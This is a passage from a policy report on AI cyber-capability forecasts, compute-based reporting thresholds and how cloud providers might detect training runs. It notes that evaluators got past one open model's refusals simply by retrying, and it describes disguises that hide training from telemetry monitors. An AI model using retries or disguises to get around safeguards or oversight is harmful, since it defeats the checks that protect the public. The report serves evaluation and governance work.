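They tested the methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks, using only models released earlier to predict those released later. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models at each stage.

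| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method was typically wrong by about eight points, but some of its test periods were only two months long, so the results are of little use for judging its accuracy over a year or more. There were also few leading models.

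The best method started from the release date, which is awkward for reporting rules. A date reflects the industry's overall progress, including better training methods and larger budgets, but it can't distinguish one company's plan from another's. If two companies intend to release leading models on the same day, the method gives both the same forecast.

A different kind of forecast uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the research non-profit METR. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique from October 2026, explains that the time horizon measures ability at software tasks precisely, but only in relation to METR's set of tasks.

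Forecasts based on time horizons also depend on assumptions about spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, partly because developers also need compute to discover better methods. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so extending the trend assumes that compute will keep growing as fast. When they used OpenAI's projection of its compute instead, they forecast that models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend. They describe their experimental evidence as limited.

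### How forecasts of hacking ability have fared

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. They predicted scores of 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best available tools for January 2026. Their central forecast for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Progress was at the very early end of that interval, or faster. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had tested the model on 35 of the 40 challenges, and it solved each one in all ten attempts. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, just short of the mark. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it left out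 the gains from letting models do more computation while working on an answer.

AISI has tracked hacking ability over a longer period with its own time horizons. The UK government published the first estimate, which was that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI dates that estimate to November 2025. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason before answering.

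If H0 is the time horizon today and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a success rate of 80%. If this task length doubles every eight months, it reaches 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. A regulator who planned for the slower trend could therefore have been unprepared for attacks that took several times as much expert work.

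In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. It did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A training run can easily outlast estimates like these. AISI revised its first estimate after about three months, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after the second. Jacaranda, the hypothetical Brazilian company, has rented its chips for five months.

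AISI never presented either figure as a prediction, and it lists several reasons for caution:

- Human experts had tried just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
- Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.
- The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt kept the results comparable but made the models look weaker than they were.
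- The trend rested on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software tasks, which was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The model therefore barely changed the general software trend, but it was far above the hacking trend. This is weak evidence that its hacking ability may have grown more than its general programming ability, because METR tests a somewhat different selection of models and AISI's tasks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely.

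Anthropic's researchers have measured a narrower skill, stealing money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated money Anthropic's models could steal had doubled every 1.1 months before Claude Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since. The researchers had expected this growth to level off eventually, but by May it had not.

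That trend can't continue for long. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in the simulation, and doubling every 0.7 months for a year would turn that into about $5 trillion. The test contained only 12 contracts, and the model had already exploited all of them. The total also depends on which contracts a model can break into, so one valuable contract can raise it sharply.

Anthropic had even less evidence about the skill that worried it most, building complete attacks from software flaws. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for this skill was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it. A benchmark that came out soon afterwards showed that closely related skills can develop unevenly. All the models could trigger the flaws they were given in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of V8's protective sandbox.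 Testing only whether models could trigger the flaws would not have revealed that difference.

People close to the technology also find it hard to judge how soon rivals will catch up. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). About three weeks later, on 30 April, AISI published tests of a second developer's model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that this model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove Graham wrong, because he may have been thinking of the whole range of Mythos Preview's skills. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had claimed a leap specifically in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

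### Whether anyone trained Mythos Preview to hack

According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these hacking skills. It said they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all.

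These claims differ, because a developer may not intend to produce a hacking model but still train on thousands of articles about vulnerabilities, or reward the model for fixing insecure code. Anthropic describes the data only in general terms, as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Outsiders can't tell from this description how much of the data concerned security.

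AISI's April tests give Anthropic's explanation some independent support. After a second developer's model reached a similar level, AISI suggested that hacking skill might be emerging as a by-product of general progress. But neither company ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same model twice, once without the security material, and compare the results.

If Anthropic is right, asking developers about the purpose of a training run would help little. A company could truthfully report that it was training a general assistant and still end up with a model that can break into computers. Forecasts of general ability would become more useful, because they would also give a rough warning of hacking ability.

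Even general ability can depart from its trend. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one index, and found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where it divided the two periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, and kept those advances secret. Someone who knew only the size of the training run could not have accounted for them.

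### What officials could learn from a report filed before training

General ability is easier to forecast than a single skill partly because errors in different directions cancel out. Suppose that a forecaster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points on any one task, and that the errors are independent. For the average of 25 tasks, the typical error is:

20 ÷ √25 = 4 percentage points

Results on real benchmarks fit this pattern. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who could use compute to predict models' combined performance on a large set of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. They also cite a finding by Ruan and colleagues that a single general factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. A dangerous skill could be part of the other 20%. Averaging also doesn't help when a new training method raises almost every score at once.

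The report in the cloud proposal and the European notice both include the size of a training run. If the developer is about as efficient as its competitors, the run's size is enough to suggest that the finished model might be among the most capable, but not to forecast a particular skill.

The developer often knows more than either form asks for. Before its large run, Jacaranda experiments on 200 rented chips. If they are H100s running at 40% of peak speed, one week gives:

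200 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 operations

This is about one two-thousandth of the 1.03 × 10^26 operations Jacaranda plans to use later. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's coding score from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, so Jacaranda could try a similar forecast before it signs the contract for 20,000 chips. It could also test its small models on individual steps of an attack. If the small models never succeeded, Jacaranda would not know whether the large model would fail too.

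A more useful report would include such results, a forecast of the final loss, a range for each benchmark score, and the tools the developer expects people to use with the model. Developers that contest a European classification can already submit forecasts, but they have a reason to forecast low scores. Officials could discourage this by comparing each forecast with the finished model and trusting a developer less if its models repeatedly did better than predicted.

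Developers would also need to update their forecasts during training. Anthropic says it saw early signs of strong general ability while training Mythos Preview, but it describes the leap in hacking ability as a finding from later tests. AISI then tested two versions of the model, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. Officials could not have learned from a forecast filed before the run which version would complete both.

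A rough forecast of general ability may be enough for Egan and Heim's scheme. The Center for Data Innovation's performance thresholds would need better forecasts to apply before training, and the record on hacking gives little reason to expect them. That record also strengthens Feldgoise and Dohmen's case for postponing the reports.

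## Does training compute single out the threatening models?

A compute threshold picks out the largest training runs, which often produce some of the most capable models of their time. Within a year or two, it becomes a poor way to find models that could help with cyber attacks, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

### How the filter can fail

Under a compute threshold, officials may receive reports on harmless models or miss threatening ones. If they lower the threshold, they miss fewer threatening models but have to read more reports on harmless ones.

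A table from Epoch AI illustrates the problem with data on real models. It lists a general ability score for each model, combined from many benchmarks, and an estimate of training compute for some models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
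| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 86 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, yet the two scored about the same. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 used more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

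Suppose officials want to hear about every model that scores above 145. Among 13 models in the table with a compute estimate, six do. Three possible thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Models above 145 that officials hear about | Models above 145 that they miss | Other models that companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

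This is a hard test for compute, because nearly all 13 were leading models of the past two years. General ability also differs from hacking ability. Most AI models use far less training compute than these 13, so even a low threshold excludes them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations by May 2025, while Epoch's full database lists over 3,700 models.

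### Why regulators still start with compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds without claiming that compute measures danger. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two would be only:

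0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The argument for using compute is that other measures are worse at the start of a run. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before it begins, and a cloud provider can check that estimate against its own records. A run of 10^26 operations is also hard to hide from the company that owns the chips.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to measure, but cutting compute without changing anything else makes the model weaker. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares most universities and small companies.

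Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is a crude measure of risk, it should trigger only light duties, such as sending a notice or testing the model, and that officials should decide on more burdensome precautions after they have better evidence. The EU already treats large websites this way, requiring any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks, whether or not anyone has shown that it does harm.

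This makes false alarms easier to accept. In the example above, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 catches one additional capable model and adds three false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a capable model is more than three times as bad as reading an unnecessary report. Few people would dispute that it is when the report is a single number and a method, but the choice is harder if every report leads to months of tests.

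### How many models exceed the thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and it couldn't rule out another 22. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. In a trial on models whose compute it knew, those estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

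Few models had reached the American figure of 10^26 by then. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available ones at two in April 2025. Both they and Epoch AI forecast a rapid rise:

| Date | Threshold | Forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | about 30 | 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
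| End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030 | 10^26 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch's ranges come from two scenarios. In one, investment levels off after the clusters already under construction. In the other, it booms until the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion.

The number of models above the threshold rises so fast because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run can reach today will be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 18 months, and many companies will be able to afford to cross it.

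The number of notices a regulator receives could be higher or lower than these figures. Epoch counts a model and its later versions as one if they share the same large training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it are one entry. It also leaves out models that nobody has announced. But Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. If the European Commission had to supervise 165 models, its unit of 37 officials would have four or five models per person.

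Outsiders are finding it harder to check such forecasts. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for most of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A government that requires notices of training runs can at least count them.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better architectures, training methods and data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C0 operations will take this many after t years:

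C(t) = C0 / g^t

Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to become good at turning software flaws into attacks, and the legal threshold is set at that same number.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
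| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If efficiency triples each year, which is the lowest estimate, a developer who wants the same ability after two years would still need just enough compute to have to notify the European Commission. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed would be well below the European threshold. At €2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall over those two years from about €140 million to about €16 million at the threefold rate, or €4 million at the sixfold rate. Cheaper chips would reduce both figures further, since Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

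The estimates of g differ mainly because they measure different things. The lowest come from studies of pre-training, which measure how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. The highest come from comparing finished models on benchmarks. A finished model also benefits from later training, text generated by a stronger model, and extra computation when it answers, so these all count as efficiency even though some only move the computation elsewhere.

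Estimates of how fast methods improve also depend on which models are compared. The first company to reach a new level often uses more compute than it needs to, and the next ones know that the goal is possible. In Epoch AI's table, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 used an eighth of the compute to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of several thousandfold, which is implausibly fast. The two companies probably differed in efficiency to begin with, and the compute estimate for Claude is rough.

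The high estimates may be more relevant to regulators than their quality suggests, because regulators want to know how soon someone else could build a similar model by any means, including copying. But the estimates describe the most efficient developers, and a company that has never trained a large model may take years to learn what DeepSeek knows.

Heim and Koessler add that falling compute requirements don't translate directly into growing danger. If defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, an alarming ability may do less harm two years later. They therefore treat g as the fastest rate at which a regulator might need to lower the threshold.

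### Compute that the threshold leaves out

In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but its published estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, with low precision, and its speculative figure for GPT-5 is slightly higher. If either estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025 was below 10^26 operations, and the American developer proposal would not have required a report on it.

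Post-training, the training done after the large initial run, can make a model much more capable. The Chinese company Z.ai released two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, that share the same pre-trained base. In the model description *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every improvement to post-training and says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. These are the developer's own claims, but if they are accurate, Heim and Koessler's rule of counting only pre-training compute would miss the difference, because that compute is identical for both models.

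Heim and Koessler foresaw such gains. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, and expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of pre-training. GLM-5.3 is consistent with this, since it still trails the best closed models. But a tenfold buffer would have put many more harmless models over the threshold.

A model can also do better by computing for longer when someone uses it. The technology news site The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the hacking tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete, in hours of human work. The length rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with ten million. Training compute was the same in both cases because the weights were the same. An attacker with a larger budget gets a more dangerous tool from the same model, and no training report could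 reflect this.

Distillation moves compute out of the total in another way. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so it can write a trillion tokens of training text for:

(2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations

That is a fiftieth of the European threshold, and under the Commission's guidelines a developer that uses the first model's text has to add only that amount to its own total.

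What a distilled model learns depends on which requests the original model answers. The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, is much weaker than American models at exploiting software. If a company's safeguards make its model refuse to help with this, a developer copying the model can collect good answers about ordinary programming but few working attacks. Nobody can confirm this explanation unless Moonshot discloses its training data.

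Even developers who want to report honestly have to decide which operations to include. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts and then learns from some of them. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's paper on the model family, describes a system that separates these two jobs to make training more efficient. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as writing one, so a model that writes ten tokens for every one it learns from uses about 3.3 times as many operations for writing as for learning.

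Take a developer that uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.1 × 10^26 for learning from attempts. Writing the attempts takes another 0.33 × 10^26. Its total is:

- 0.7 × 10^26 if only pre-training counts;
- 0.8 × 10^26 if learning from the attempts counts too;
- 1.13 × 10^26 if writing them also counts.

Only the last is above the American figure. The Commission's broad approach, which includes discarded samples of training text, suggests that the highest total applies. The American developer proposal included reinforcement learning but didn't address this question.

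### Open-weight models about half a year behind

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two open-weight models AISI tested by July 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro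 did worse.

Safeguards made little difference, as the testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Only eight of the short tasks were at expert level, so the results are weaker evidence about the hardest work. AISI notes that they also don't show how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview. Some evidence on that comes from Kimi K3, which AISI tested with the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. On average,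 Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

The difference was greater on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 software. The leading American models managed to run their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. An open model may therefore be able to attack a small, badly defended company even though it still can't build the most serious kind of attack on a browser.

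Later measurements put the lag nearer the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In general ability, Epoch found that the gap had averaged only four months since January.

A notice about a large closed training run could still be useful, because defenders would know roughly when to expect a new level of ability and that a freely available version may follow about half a year after release. But officials can't assume they will also get a notice about the open model. Epoch AI estimates that earlier models from the same two companies, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, took 4.4 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, both below the European threshold. The same table has no estimate for GLM-5.

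Once a model's weights are public, a rule that covers only training does little, because attackers can remove the safeguards and use the model without a large training run. The developer can't withdraw the copies either. To act on an open-weight model, officials need to know about it before its release.

### Proposals to repair the threshold

One proposal is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, which officials could plan for. But the threshold would rise four- or fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability fell at least threefold, so the ratio between them would grow at least 12-fold every year. The rule therefore suits a government that wants to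 watch the most advanced models, but not one that wants to know who can build a model above some fixed level of hacking ability.

To keep covering models of a given ability, officials would have to lower the threshold each year, and more and more small developers would have to report. Heim and Koessler consider this a dilemma. They would let the threshold move in either direction, and would raise it if experience showed that models just above it were safe. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold without a new law.

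Developers could instead report "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Estimates of that gain are too uncertain for this to be practical. One year after the reference date, a run of 10^25 operations would count as 3 × 10^25 at the lowest estimate and 6 × 10^26 at the highest. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, partly because someone has to choose a test for comparing old and new methods.

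The Center for Data Innovation prefers tests of what models can do. If officials test only the models above a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend, they can release harmless models from further duties, but they will never test the threatening models below it. Finding those requires a law that covers any model that exceeds the compute threshold or does well enough on a test. In the example with 13 models, a perfect test applied after a 10^25 threshold would clear the three models reported unnecessarily but miss the four capable models below the threshold.

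A lower threshold for models trained mainly on security material would resemble the one Biden's order set for biological data. Heim and Koessler think such thresholds make sense only if compute predicts ability in that field and few developers are above the line. Another problem is that a developer would not expect the security threshold to apply if it had not explicitly trained its model for hacking, which Anthropic says was the case with Mythos Preview.

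A law can also combine training compute with company size, covering developers that meet both thresholds or either one. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers with both a very large run and high revenue. This spares small developers but also exempts a little-known company with a very capable model. A law that covered companies with either a very large run or very high spending would include smaller models from the biggest developers, such as o1-mini, and a large run by a newcomer like Jacaranda. It would still miss a small group that trains an open-weight model further for hacking, because this requires little compute or money.

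## Can a cloud provider recognise a training run?

A cloud provider can easily spot an order large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations because the order is in its billing records. If it also measures power use and network traffic, it can usually tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, as long as the customer isn't hiding it. The provider can't tell whether the model is learning to hack. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on one to eight chips, and the one study of a whole data centre used simulated data.

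### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It found that providers already collect much of the information they would need to recognise large training runs. They collect it mainly to bill customers and keep the machines working.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer distort it? |
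|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the work becomes less efficient |
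| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally can't inspect it |

How a customer wants its chips linked is a useful early sign of training. A company that runs a finished model for its users can spread the work over many separate machines. In training, the chips have to combine their results repeatedly, so an order for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network suggests a training run. Once training starts, the chips should stay steadily busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet, whereas a chatbot's chips receive questions and send answers all day.

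How much a provider can measure depends on the kind of rental. Often the provider's software sits between the customer and the hardware and can read the chips' activity. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, but the provider still controls the network and can measure the machine's power use from outside.

None of these measurements reveal the training data, the model's design or its purpose. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep the service running or comply with the law. The trade association SIIA was therefore right that a provider can't see what a model will be able to do, but many providers can see more of how customers use the chips than SIIA described.

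### What the bill alone reveals

At 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs this many operations in an hour:

(989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or some 29,000 chips for 100 days. No provider could overlook an order of that size. The sign is much weaker for a smaller run, or when several providers share the work:

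| Run | Chip-hours at each provider | Chips for 100 days | Price at €2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, one provider | 70 million | 29,000 | €140 million |
| 10^26 operations, ten equal providers | 7 million | 2,900 | €14 million |
| 10^25 operations, one provider | 7 million | 2,900 | €14 million |

A provider that hosts a tenth of a training run of 10^26 operations has the same billing record as one that hosts an entire run of 10^25. The same record could also come from a customer using 2,900 chips to run a popular chatbot or hundreds of small experiments.

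A bill can rule out a training run more conclusively than it can confirm one. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so a customer that has used fewer than 28 million H100-hours can't have performed 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the limit is about 14 million. The provider can clear any customer below these limits from its bill alone, as long as the customer has no chips elsewhere.

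When a customer exceeds the limit, the provider knows only that a reportable run was possible. *Governing Through the Cloud* advises providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount of computation. A customer that rents 29,000 chips for ten days and then leaves has done only a tenth of the computation in a 10^26-operation training run, but few tasks other than training need so many chips at once. The rest of the run may be taking place at another provider.

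### How workload classification works

To find out what a large customer is doing with its chips, a provider can use workload classification, which means inferring the kind of computation from outside signs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this in four steps:

1. They recorded nine signals from each chip every second, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic.
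2. They cut the recordings into windows of 30 seconds and calculated summary figures for each, called features. Examples are the average power, how regularly it rises and falls, and how closely it follows memory use.
3. They gave a computer program many windows of known work, from which it built 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a new window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and together the trees give a probability that the chip is training.
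4. They set a probability above which a window counts as training. A lower setting catches more training but also causes more false alarms.

The method can work because chips that train a model have to correct its parameters as well as run it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this triples the energy needed per token, however the customer disguises the run. But a provider can measure energy and can't count tokens, so a customer that trains a model would look about the same on energy use as one that runs a finished model on three times as many tokens. The regular rhythm of training and the brief change in power during each update are better clues.

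Rahman and Tajdari's program was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. But more than half of their runs were training, which is unlikely to be true of a provider's customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 rentals, and only ten of them are for training. The program would then produce:

0.989 × 10 ≈ 10 correct alarms

0.0306 × 990 ≈ 30 false alarms

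Three out of four alarms would be false. Watching for longer would remove some of them, but a customer whose ordinary work resembles training would keep causing alarms. The provider would do better to check the bills first, to find which customers have enough chip-hours for a reportable run. If there are only 20, and ten of them are training, it can expect less than one false alarm.

### Experiments with and without disguise

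Earlier research mostly assumed that nobody was trying to hide what they were running. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2022 experiment by Weiss and colleagues that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads from ten model architectures, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. It warns that researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use. It also warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

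Several studies from 2026 also tested disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer chip than the H100 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe to check whether a chip did only the work its operator had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

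| Study | Data | Without disguise | With disguise | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, at most eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises | Chip readings that nobody has falsified |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection of the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule | Physical access to the chip's power cables |
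| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows | All 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test | A declaration and clean recordings of the permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day | A meter that the operator can't touch |

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise in five rounds, improving the program after each. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The 43–87% range is for new disguises, designed by someone who knew exactly how an earlier version worked. When disguised training ran on several chips at once, the program caught at least 99.6% of it, even with new disguises. This is encouraging because any large run needs many chips, but results from eight chips may not hold for 29,000.

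Disguising a training run also slows it down. The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If a large cluster slowed by the same amount, a run that normally takes 100 days and costs €140 million would take about 140 to 325 days and cost roughly €195 million to €455 million. The extra time and expense would deter many companies, though perhaps not a government.

Kimpson's approach needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the chip's current while it was idle or running a finished model, and had a program raise an alarm whenever the current looked different, typically with a delay of three seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If that rate were typical, a provider that watched 20,000 chips separately would get about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The provider would have to watch a sample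 of chips, or react only when many chips gave the same signal.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which made the mistake obvious. When the recordings contained training, accidentally or deliberately, the monitor could miss hidden training and give no sign of the error. Inspectors therefore have to control how the recordings are made and regularly test the monitor with training they have started themselves.

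To detect training in a whole data centre, Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for a regular rise and fall in its power use. This happens because all the chips in a large run compute and then exchange results, about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts, so they used a method from sonar and astronomy that can follow slow changes in frequency. In the simulation, the method detected training even when the run used only a fifth of the power that went to AI work. The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

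The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, so an innocent data centre would cause about three false alarms over the 288 windows in a day. A single test that combines the windows wrongly flags about one innocent data centre in 1,000 over a day. Against the most effective disguise, this test still caught 87% of training runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

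These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The researchers took the training pattern from published measurements but had to construct the pattern for running finished models. Any other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm, and equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the grid could flatten the signal.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than these results suggest, because most of the computing can go to generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users. If a developer generates these attempts on separate chips, a classifier could label most of the training run as ordinary use of a finished model.

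### Training at several sites or through several providers

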